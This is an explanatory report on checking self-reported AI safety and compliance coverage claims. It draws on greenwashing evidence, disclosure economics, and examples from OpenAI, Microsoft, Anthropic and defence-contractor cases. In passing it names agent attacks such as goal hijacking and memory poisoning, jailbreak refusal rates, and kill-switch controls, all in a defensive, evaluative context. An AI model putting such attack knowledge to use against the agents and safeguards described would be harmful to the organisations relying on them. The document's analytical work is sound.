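# Checking self-reported AI safety and compliance claims

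## What a coverage claim is and how it resembles a green claim

Companies that build or sell AI regularly publish statements about how well their products meet safety frameworks, technical standards, laws and lists of known risks. Such a statement is a coverage claim when it asserts that a product, model or company meets, handles or monitors some share of a defined set of requirements, risks or systems. The share can be a number, as in "all ten risks", or a word such as "aligned" or "sufficient". Each item in the set is a requirement, and the measures a company says it uses to meet it are its controls. The company making the claim, the claimant, normally also holds the evidence for it. A claim is inflated if it would lead a reasonable reader to believe more than that evidence supports, whether or not anyone intended this.

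Most of the measured evidence on inflated claims comes from environmental marketing, an older field in which European authorities have collected claims and checked them one by one. How far that evidence applies to AI claims depends on how closely they resemble environmental ones.

### Three current examples

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That made Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under that framework. OpenAI wrote the requirements and also judged whether it had met them. Under the framework's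 April 2025 version, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the process and recommends the safeguards.

OpenAI published results from its own cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, to support its claim. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. How reassuring this is depends on which requests OpenAI included and how many of the remaining 8.5% its other safeguards would stop, and readers can't determine either from the announcement.

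In April 2026 Microsoft released a free toolkit that controls what AI agents may do. An agent is a program that acts through tools such as email or databases. In its announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), Microsoft called the toolkit the first to address all ten agentic AI risks on the OWASP list. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community under a nonprofit foundation, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Its list includes goal hijacking, in which an attacker's text redirects the agent, and the poisoning of an agent's memory.

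Microsoft's documentation for the same toolkit gives the figure in two other forms. *OWASP Compliance* marks all ten risks "Covered". *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which carries a disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment and not a third-party audit, rates eight of eleven risks "Full" and three "Partial". On that page, seven of the ten risks on OWASP's list are rated "Full". One page also describes approval workflows that make a person confirm high-risk actions, while the other lists the lack of such workflows as a known gap. The pages may describe different versions of the software. A buyer who read only the announcement would have no reason to look for these differences.

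Compliance software can lead to the same sort of claim about laws and standards. Agent Compliance, a component of Microsoft's toolkit, grades a deployment and maps it to the EU AI Act, the American health-privacy law HIPAA and SOC 2. Microsoft also lists the toolkit's "alignment" with other frameworks on the OWASP Compliance page. The entry for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework reads "Govern, Map, Measure, Manage functions addressed". Those four functions are the framework's top-level headings, so the entry amounts to a claim to cover the whole framework. The entry for the EU AI Act names risk classification, audit trails and human oversight. These are topics in the Act, but a tool can address all of them even if no system that uses it complies with the law.

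### The frameworks behind the claims

Five names recur in claims of this kind, and what it takes to satisfy them varies a good deal.

- SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, chiefly for security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period. Neither is about how an AI model behaves.
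- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and risk procedures an organisation keeps. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. The certificate belongs to the organisation and does not vouch for any one model.
- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST issues no certificate for it, so nobody can pass or fail.
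- The EU AI Act is a binding European regulation from 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest product requirements on the high-risk ones, with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.
- SB 53 is a California law from 2025. Under it the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents.

A sales page can therefore list "Aligned with NIST" beside "SOC 2 Type 2" even though an outside accountant has attested only to the second.

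### Who relies on the claims, and who can check them

Buyers use coverage claims to choose among products, and often repeat them to their own customers. Investors read them for signs of future legal trouble. Regulators and legislators use them as a first account of what a company has done, and the public has little other information.

All of these readers have difficulty checking a claim because the evidence is in the claimant's systems and records. Even an official may be unable to find out what a figure covers. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was answering questions about security incidents from Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. The exchange concerned three incidents, and the company said it had reviewed 141,006 runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked which time period, models and types of evaluation those runs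 covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. Without an answer to the first question, readers cannot tell what share of the relevant runs the company reviewed.

Professionals who check products against standards classify checks by the checker's relation to the claimant. In first-party checking, the claimant checks itself, as Microsoft did in its self-assessment. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra is also mainly first-party, although OpenAI brought in outsiders to attack the model during testing. In second-party checking, the checker is someone with a stake in the result, typically a customer who audits a supplier before signing a contract. In third-party checking, the checker is a body independent of both seller and buyer.

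METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. Anthropic gave the reviewers non-public material that other outsiders do not get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's low-risk conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, and cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. The reviewers also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Few buyers could have done this review, and hardly any would have had access to the non-public material.

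### Greenwashing and the European Commission's study

Greenwashing means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The European Commission uses the word somewhat more widely, to cover environmental claims that are unclear or poorly substantiated, so a true but vague slogan can count. The Commission reported in its *Proposal for a Directive on substantiation and communication of explicit environmental claims* (2023) that 53.3% of environmental claims are vague, misleading or unfounded and that 40% are unsubstantiated. Both numbers come from *Environmental claims in the EU*, a study that McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020) at Milieu Consulting and Ipsos carried out under contract to the Commission.

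In the first part of the study, mystery shoppers and advertising analysts screened a random selection of 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements, across 52 product categories and 15 member states. They subjectively judged that 23% of these carried at least one potentially misleading claim. In the second part, national legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They judged whether the claim was clear, whether it was accurate, and whether the seller could support it with publicly available evidence, and they wrote to the seller if they found no evidence themselves. They counted a claim as misleading if it failed any of these tests, and 80 did, which gives the 53.3%. They found 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated, and 31 failed all three tests. Another 12 failed only because their wording was vague.

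To learn how claims mislead, the team gave priority to claims that the screeners had already marked as misleading and preferred claims outside the official labelling schemes, so the 150 were not a random sample. McGuinn and colleagues therefore called their conclusions qualitative and warned that many judgements fell into grey areas, with different experts sometimes grading very similar claims differently. The 53.3% failure rate applies to claims that were mostly already under suspicion. The random part of the study gives some support to a figure of that size, since more than half of the pages and advertisements that made an explicit claim, in words or with a label, contained a doubtful one. But that result rests on quick impressions rather than a day of research per claim.

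The 40% figure has been reported less accurately. In most of the 61 unsubstantiated cases, the seller had offered some evidence, but the expert found it incomplete or unpersuasive. The European Commission's web page *Green claims* gives the same figure as the share of claims that "have no supporting evidence". The Commission overstated its own statistic by dropping a qualifier, even though it had nothing to sell.

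### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI coverage claims most resemble green claims in that buyers cannot see the quality being claimed, and so cannot see how much the claim covers. One pasta in the study was labeled "certified GMO-free", but the certificate covered only the feed of the hens that laid the eggs in the recipe. When consumer authorities examined 344 sustainability claims in 2020, they had trouble in half the cases telling whether the claim covered the whole product or just one component.

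Anthropic's February report had a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August that the report had left out its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. The filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run there for eleven months. Anthropic then raised February's risk rating from "very low" to "low". Nothing in the article suggests that Anthropic intended to mislead. METR's review could hardly have caught the omission, since it covered a different section.

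Reporting in both fields is also largely voluntary, and both have many competing standards. The Commission's proposal cites an assessment of 232 ecolabels active in the EU, in which almost half had weak verification or none. It adds that consumers do not know the difference between labels certified by third parties and those that companies award themselves. Some producers have invented their own logos, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. McGuinn and colleagues found that independent certification greatly improved the clarity of claims. This is a reason to expect some benefit from it in AI, provided that the certificate covers what the buyer cares about.

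AI safety claims differ from many green claims in how well they can be measured. A refrigerator in the study carried the claim "the highest energy class", which the expert could quickly refute because the label read A++ and the scale went up to A+++. Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in tonnes using agreed methods. Many other green claims, such as "natural", cannot be measured this way, but AI safety has no agreed unit at all. Anthropic's step from "very low" to "low" is not tied to a public scale, and OpenAI's 91.5% comes from the company's own set of tests, so it cannot be compared with a rival's figure.

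AI products also change much faster than most products with a green label. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. By 22 September, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of the card's alignment evaluations and added results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A coverage claim that was accurate on release day could be out of date within the month, whereas a refrigerator's energy rating describes the same machine for years. However, some AI claims can be checked quickly. Anyone can install Microsoft's toolkit and attack it the same afternoon, while a shopper has no similar way to check on the hens.

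Lawmakers also began addressing green claims earlier, though progress has been uneven. Stricter EU rules on misleading environmental claims took effect on 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026). The companion proposal, which would require companies to substantiate their claims in a set way, has stalled. The Commission announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal but still listed it as pending that October, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

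### AI washing is a different fault

The term "AI washing" is modelled on greenwashing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines it as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities for gain. Examples include a company that rebrands a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered" and one that advertises a service as fully autonomous when it relies on human staff. Elsayed also counts "ethics/trustwashing" as a type, such as an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits to support it.

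For checking purposes, it is better to limit AI washing to the first sense, overstating a product's use of AI or what the AI can do, and to treat overstated safety separately. OpenAI's announcement about Astra, for example, makes strong claims about both capability and safeguards, and the capability claim could be accurate while the safeguards claim was inflated. The two also require different evidence. A checker exposes AI washing by showing that the product does less than the seller promised. Overstated safety usually comes to light when the product does something the claimant said its controls would prevent, or when it turns out that nobody tested whether they would.

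### The order of a check

A check of a coverage claim runs roughly from the easiest steps to the most demanding. Knowing beforehand why self-reported figures tend to drift upward helps the checker see where to look. The checker then works out what the figure counts, reads the surrounding documents for warning signs, and compares any outside ratings, including ones that disagree. The next step is to test a sample of the claim itself. If the test needs access that the checker lacks, somebody has to choose an outside checker and decide who pays and what that checker may see. If the claimant will not produce its evidence or has published something false, the checker can turn to disclosure law. The check ends with a written verdict, worded no more strongly than the evidence allows.

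## Why self-reported figures drift upward

Economists argue that self-reported figures should need little checking under certain conditions, but coverage claims fail several of those conditions in ways that favour overstatement. The argument is that sellers of good products gain by proving their quality and buyers draw conclusions about sellers who stay silent, so the truth comes out without a regulator.

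### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because truth-in-advertising laws apply. A buyer who notices that something is missing assumes it was very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything, since the buyer would otherwise assume something worse than the truth.

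Suppose five vendors meet 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 of ten requirements, and buyers know this spread but not which vendor is which. If all five stay silent, buyers treat each as meeting six, the average. The vendor that meets ten therefore gains by proving its score. The four silent vendors now average five, so the vendor that meets eight proves its score too. The average of the rest drops to four, and this continues until only the vendor that meets two stays silent, because it has nothing to gain by proving its score. Economists call this unravelling.

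*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the theory that sellers will voluntarily disclose their quality, and several fit AI badly. One is that quality lies along a single well-defined dimension, but AI safety has no agreed unit. Another is that sellers know their own quality, but Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey for its low-risk conclusion suggests that a developer may know less about its product than the theory requires. Testing also costs money, and some economic models predict that sellers test less when they have to publish the results. In Dranove and Jin's example, a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose every finding. An AI developer could limit jailbreak tests for the same reason.

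Buyers also need to be suspicious when a seller leaves information out, and often they aren't. Restaurants rarely posted their hygiene reports until regulators made them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, so they probably withheld information because they correctly expected it to work.

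### What changes when a seller can exaggerate

Milgrom's salesman can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas a vendor whose evidence sits in its own systems can do both. If the vendor that meets two requirements can claim ten without consequence, all five vendors will claim ten and buyers will learn nothing from the claims. They will value every product at the average of six, so the vendor that does meet ten will get no credit for the other four.

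Most real claims fall between these extremes, because exaggeration is possible but has some downside for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models this case. A sender has a true quality *t* between 0 and 1, reports a quality *t′*, and bears a lying cost *k* × *C*(*t′*, *t*) that grows ever faster as the lie gets bigger. The number *k* scales this cost, which can come from the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying records, or reluctance to lie. Almost every sender overstates in this model. Low-quality senders each inflate to a different level, so readers can still infer their true quality, but better senders bunch together on the highest reports because the scale has a top. Coverage figures also have a top, at 100% or ten out of ten.

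Kartik's model also explains why honest vendors inflate their reports. Once readers expect inflation, they mark every report down, so a vendor that tells the truth looks worse than it is. In the invented example, if a vendor meets six requirements and says "six", readers might assume it meets only four. Reports come close to the truth when lying costs are very high, but they become extremely inflated and tell readers little as those costs shrink towards zero.

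The reader in the model isn't fooled on average, because they know how much to discount the reported figure, but few buyers of AI products know that. The figure alone is least informative when a vendor claims full coverage, as Microsoft does with its ten out of ten, because vendors with complete coverage and vendors with most of it both have reason to make that claim.

### When overstating pays

Overstating pays when the extra profit from the claim is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty:

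extra profit > probability of detection × penalty

In a hypothetical example, an inflated claim brings a vendor $2 million in extra profit, the chance of detection is 5%, and the penalty is $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $1 million, or $50,000, which is a fortieth of the gain. To deter the vendor, the penalty would have to reach $2 million ÷ 0.05, or $40 million. Even certain detection wouldn't be enough at the original penalty, because the vendor would still keep $1 million. If outside checks raised the chance of detection to 50%, a $4 million penalty would be enough.

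The calculation leaves out lost reputation, discussed below, and conscience. Conscience does matter. Kartik cites experiments in which people avoided lying even when it carried no penalty.

Nobody can observe the true probability of detection, because undetected false claims don't show up in any data, but enforcement records give some idea of it. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought 37 environmental cases from 1990 to 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. The paper concludes that companies probably saw little risk of punishment.

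*Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the odds of detection rise. It follows 7,939 companies in 53 countries as governments and stock exchanges introduced mandatory reporting on environmental, social and governance matters, and counts the misleading statements on these subjects that the media and outside groups flagged. The chance that a company was flagged in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9%, though it should have fallen if the mandates deterred exaggeration.

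The rise was stronger among large companies, companies followed by analysts, and companies in countries with a free press. Akyildirim and colleagues argue from this pattern that mandates made existing exaggeration easier to catch, since an increase in exaggeration would be expected where fewer people were watching. This inference is sensible, and it implies that before the mandates outsiders had been missing misleading claims even at companies they watched closely.

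### What buyers want from a claim

Many buyers need the claim to complete their paperwork, though the argument so far has assumed that they want to know the truth. A procurement officer with a checklist has to record that a vendor holds a SOC 2 report or "aligns with NIST", and the officer's job is done once the document is in the file. Finding a gap would delay a purchase that colleagues are waiting for, and the company might later have to explain what it knew.

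If the contract makes the vendor promise that the product complies, the buyer has passed on part of the liability and has less reason to pay for a check. The buyer's own customers may then ask whether the product complies, and the buyer can give them the vendor's figure without anyone having to read the report behind it.

Dranove and Jin describe buyers in older markets who may prefer lenient or slow-changing assessments. A motorist taking a car for a smog check wants a pass, so an inspector known for easy passes can gain business. Some large investors' rules require them to sell any bond whose rating drops below investment grade. Selling is expensive, so these investors may prefer ratings that change slowly.

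The smog check is the worse of the two comparisons for AI, because a motorist hardly suffers from their own car's dirty exhaust, while a company that deploys an unsafe AI agent can lose its own data. Buyers are therefore likely to care more about whether a claim is true when a failure would hurt them directly than when it would mainly hurt their users or the public.

### The greenhouse gas registry

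The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies reported their own cuts in greenhouse gases. Its 1994 guidelines were "intentionally flexible", to attract as many participants as possible, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). Participants chose which gases to report and whether to cover the whole company or a single project. Through the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations took part. For 1998, participants claimed to have reduced or offset 212 million metric tons, about 3.2% of US emissions and almost three times the figure for the first year, according to ES Magazine's *Voluntary greenhouse gas emission reductions continue to rise*.

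Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon tested the electric utilities' claims against the fuel-use data that utilities must file separately with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Fuel use shows how much a company really emitted. According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), an early version of the study compared eight years of registry reports with the fuel-use data. Of 550 reports to the registry, 323 came from companies whose emissions had gone up. The announcement gives this as "about 60 percent of companies", but 550 is the number of reports, and a company could file one every year.

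In the published version, *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011), Kim and Lyon found that participants in the registry as a group increased their emissions over time while reporting reductions, whereas utilities that stayed out decreased theirs. Participation had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to output). Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure. Companies facing pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that the groups regarded the programme as greenwash.

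Most of the reports could have been true. Lyon said in 2007 that the companies weren't lying but were "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules". A utility could report its best project and leave out the rest of the company. It could measure a cut against any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or a hypothetical level of emissions it would otherwise have reached. Participants also tended to face growing demand, so part of the increase came from selling more electricity. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that any single company reported falsely, but it shows that the reported reductions were a very poor guide to what the companies emitted.

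A company making an AI coverage claim similarly chooses which list of requirements to use, which version of the product to assess, and what counts as "covered". Kim and Lyon could measure the effect of such choices because the law already required utilities to file a second record. Readers of an AI coverage claim seldom have a second record to compare it with.

The department tightened the rules in 2006 and required participants to report on the whole company. In 2025 it proposed to rescind its requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group.

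Mandatory reporting in a standard format has done better. Emissions fell 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output*. But companies with plants on both sides of the 25,000-ton reporting threshold appear to have shifted production to the smaller plants, which outsiders could not scrutinise as easily.

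### How overstatement arises inside a company

The registry shows what companies did under loose rules but not why. Delmas and Burbano offer a framework for the causes, not a measurement of them, since they draw mostly on general research in management and psychology. They name weak and uncertain regulation as the main driver of greenwashing and say that pressure from consumers, investors and competitors adds to it. The bank UBS, for instance, adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind competitors in its public commitments.

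Companies can overstate their claims without dishonesty in several ways. A marketing department may overstate a product because it seldom talks to the people who build it. This could explain the mismatch between Microsoft's announcement and its documentation. Managers may also announce a commitment and intend to do the work later, then put it off again when the time comes.

People also judge their own chances by their plans rather than by past results. Delmas and Burbano cite a survey of new entrepreneurs in which 80% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third put it at 100%. On average, they put the chance for a business like theirs at 59%. A safety team that has designed a control and scheduled its release may already count it as coverage for much the same reason.

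There is some evidence that companies suffer when others in their industry exaggerate their use of AI. In *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort statements about AI in the annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2024. They separated statements that gave checkable facts, such as patents or revenue, from vague ones that gave only plans and visions. Companies whose industry peers made more vague statements later produced fewer green patents, and the effect was worse for small companies and in highly competitive sectors. Li and colleagues think that exaggeration by competitors takes customers and financing away from companies doing real work.

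This evidence applies only indirectly to safety claims, because the study concerns AI washing rather than overstated safety. The raw correlation is also weak (−0.18), and a vague statement isn't necessarily false. If the same pressure applies to safety, though, a vendor that publishes an honest "seven of ten" will lose sales to one that publishes "ten of ten".

Not every company's figures drift upward. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon also describe "undue modesty", or companies understating their environmental performance, and fear of liability can have a similar effect on AI companies. A checker should expect overstatement more often than understatement but not assume it in any particular case.

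### Whether reputation, repeat business and insurers hold claims down

Defenders of self-reporting can reasonably reply that a vendor selling to the same customers every year risks much more than one fine. In the invented example, suppose that exposure would also cost the vendor $39 million in future profit. With the $1 million penalty, the total loss would be $40 million, and overstating would no longer pay even at a 5% chance of detection. A large developer with many contracts to renew might well have that much at stake, but a start-up whose founders hope to sell it within two years does not.

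But the threat of losing repeat business works only if customers find out that a claim was false. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers who got no repeated feedback lacked scepticism, and much of the feedback on AI products doesn't show whether safety claims are true. Customers learn within a week whether an AI agent is slow or makes mistakes. They may never learn whether its protection against memory poisoning works, because no attack comes or nobody notices the one that does. Even after a visible failure, the cause can be hard to trace, just as a driver can't easily tell whether a defect or hard driving wore out the brakes. Repeat business should therefore restrain claims about capability better than claims about safety.

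A misleading claim hurts a company's reputation with investors only after it is exposed. Akyildirim and colleagues found that share prices fell around the dates of such incidents, and that the falls were larger after reporting became mandatory. The increase was concentrated in severe, novel and widely reported cases, which are easier to verify. Delmas and Burbano note that very profitable companies can absorb the damage more easily.

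Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to find out whether a claim is true, because they have money at stake. Dranove and Jin note that many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without a credential. This makes the credential essential to a hospital but doesn't by itself give the insurer more information about the care. Likewise, an insurer of AI companies that relied on the same checklist as the procurement office would make a ticked box more valuable without making it more accurate. An insurer that tested products before setting its price would raise the chance of detecting false claims, and the arithmetic above shows how much difference that can make.

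The utilities in the registry are hard for the defenders to explain. They were large, long-established companies that dealt with regulators regularly, yet they reported reductions while their emissions grew. However, many of their customers had no other supplier, so they had little reason to fear losing repeat business. AI vendors face more competition. Some also correct themselves, as Anthropic did with its February risk report, though by then readers had been relying on the lower rating for about six months.

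## Taking a coverage figure apart

A coverage figure is a fraction. The requirements that the claimant counts as covered go on top, and the requirements that it thinks should count at all go underneath:

coverage = requirements counted as covered ÷ (all requirements in the set − requirements excluded)

Most claimants publish only the result, so a check starts by writing out the fraction and finding what belongs in each place. "All ten risks" is 10 ÷ (10 − 0). "Aligned with NIST" contains no numbers, and the checker has to ask for them. Six questions recover most of what is missing:

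- What is the set of requirements, and which edition of it did the claimant use?
- Who chose the set?
- What did the claimant leave out?
- What counts as covered?
- Which version and configuration of the product does the figure describe?
- On what date was it true?

It is easy to overlook which edition of a list a coverage figure is based on. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), another coverage mapping for its agent toolkit, cites the 2025 edition of the OWASP list as its reference. But Microsoft notes that the mapping uses the 2023 risk categories, and that the 2025 edition renumbered several risks and renamed others. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* uses version 0.1 of a list that OWASP is still testing, which covers a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Microsoft discloses both facts, but a salesperson who repeats the result is unlikely to mention them.

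A claimant has the most freedom when it writes its own set, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework. It still has some when it chooses among public sets, because it can advertise the one on which it does best.

### From 95% to 30%

Suppose a vendor advertises 95% coverage of a framework that has 120 requirements. When the checker asks how the figure was calculated, the vendor explains that it excluded 20 requirements, some as "not applicable" and some as "the customer's responsibility". It then mapped 95 of the other 100, meaning that someone on its staff matched each one to a feature or document. With the 20 included, coverage is 95 ÷ 120, or 79%.

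Next the checker asks what evidence exists for each of the 95. A requirement can reach four evidence levels:

- *Mapped*: someone has linked the requirement to a feature or document.
- *Control in place*: the feature exists and is switched on.
- *Shown to operate*: logs or other records show that the control worked over a period.
- *Tested and passed on the current version*: someone tried to make the control fail in the product now on sale, and it held.

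In this example the vendor has a control in place for 60 requirements, evidence of operation for 42, and a passed test on the current version for 36.

| Evidence level | Requirements | Share of all 120 | Share of the 100 the vendor kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped | 95 | 79% | 95% |
| Control in place | 60 | 50% | 60% |
| Shown to operate | 42 | 35% | 42% |
| Tested and passed on the current version | 36 | 30% | 36% |

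The 95% and the 30% describe the same product. The 30% means that nobody has shown that the product passes the other 84 requirements, not that it fails them. It also helps to ask about the gaps between levels. For 35 requirements, the vendor has a mapping but no control. Another six have working controls but no current pass, so either the controls failed a test or the vendor tested only an older version.

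Gaps this large occur in practice. The US Department of Defense has contractors score themselves on 110 security controls. A contractor starts at 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, depending on how badly its absence exposes the network. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104, which implies that at least 104 of the controls, about 95%, were in place. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the company had implemented 22% of the controls.

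### How a figure grows without an outright lie

Every exclusion shrinks the denominator and raises the result, even when nobody intends it. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) scored 12 language models on tests they had matched to the EU AI Act. They couldn't run some tests on models that companies offer only through a restricted interface, so they left those tests out of the averages. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84 out of 1, and Claude 3 Opus second with 0.82. Both averages are incomplete and include results copied from official reports. Llama 3-70B came third with 0.79, and its average had neither problem. The paper marks the affected scores with symbols, but a press release quoting "0.84" would probably omit them.

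A coverage figure can also include work that the vendor leaves to the customer. Below its table of ten "Covered" risks, Microsoft advises customers to add further defences to the toolkit's controls, and describes those defences in a separate document on limitations. The "Covered" marks don't show how much of the protection depends on customers adding them.

The same table presents a mapping as compliance. Its summary line reads "Mappings in place for all 10 risk categories", which is the lowest evidence level, but the column above it reads "Covered". For goal hijacking, Microsoft gives a few lines of code in which a read-only rule stops an agent from deleting a database. The example doesn't show what would happen if an attacker redirected the agent to read confidential files and pass them on, which a read-only rule might allow.

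A large number of tests doesn't prove that a risk is covered either. HUMMBL's *Security Coverage* advertises "10/10 Risks Covered" and 927 tests. For goal hijacking, the company lists 27 tests of a kill switch that halts the agent. A kill switch helps only after something has detected the hijack, so the checker would want to know whether any of the 27 tests includes an attempt to hijack an agent.

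Equal weights can hide a serious gap behind many trivial successes. Guldimann and colleagues used simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That is defensible, but the result depends on the level at which they average. Yi-34B Chat scores 0.75 if each of the Act's broad principles counts equally and 0.68 if each underlying requirement does. The Department of Defense instead subtracts more for serious omissions, which is why a contractor can score far below zero. For a figure without weights, the checker can ask for a separate count of the requirements whose failure would do the most harm. If the 120 include 12 such requirements and the vendor has tested two of them, the 30% overstates how much of the most important testing has been done.

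Vendors may also count one control several times. In Microsoft's mapping, the trust scores that agents give one another appear under identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. The kill switch appears under both rogue agents and unexpected code execution. This isn't an error, because one control can reduce several risks. But a buyer may take ten marks for ten independent protections, when an attacker who defeats the trust scores weakens three of them at once. The number of separate controls is therefore as informative as the coverage figure.

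Coverage depends as much on the configuration as on the product. Microsoft's policy engine has a strict mode that blocks whatever the customer hasn't allowed, a permissive mode that allows whatever the customer hasn't forbidden, and an audit mode that only keeps a log. In audit mode, the engine would log an attack without blocking it, but the ten marks don't indicate which mode they apply to.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, measured how much test conditions can change a model's safety score. They reworded 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in several ways and also placed them in simulated workplaces. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 out of 100 on the published wording and 52 in the simulated workplaces, so its developer would have a reason to quote the higher score. Claude Haiku 4.5's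 score rose from 87 on the published wording to 93 in the simulated workplaces.

Emmerson and colleagues then compared each model's average with a worst-case score, which keeps only the lowest result for each item. Across 18 models the score fell by 14 to 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B from 72 to 36. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because the lowest of several noisy results is always below their average. A human rater also judged that about one in six sampled rewrites had changed the harm being tested. The true effect is therefore probably smaller, but a developer can still get a much higher score by reporting only its best condition.

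In an extreme case, the configuration behind a figure may not exist. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes a reported security score of 98 for the whole Georgia Tech campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. According to its complaint (Department of Justice, 2024), the laboratory that handled the sensitive data had no score. The parties settled, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

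A claimant can also fail to update an old result. After the consultant's finding, MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's system for eleven months and replaced it only after receiving a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the company's settlement the first based on a contractor's failure to update a self-assessed score.

An AI product's test results can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of an advisory chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the chatbot is assessed, the company updates the documents, and the share of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the company may not think that new documents qualify. The figures are illustrative, but the example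 shows why using the same model doesn't guarantee that an assessment is still current.

### What "compliant with" means

Even with the fraction complete, "compliant" means different things depending on who wrote the requirements.

For a law, it means that the company meets every duty that applies to its role and product on that date, and regulators and courts make the final decision. The date matters a good deal for the EU AI Act. The EU postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), but the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI began in August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). A company that sells recruitment software could therefore truthfully call itself compliant today without meeting the high-risk requirements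 a buyer probably has in mind. Microsoft's page still lists the Act with the date "Aug 2026" because Microsoft last updated the page in March.

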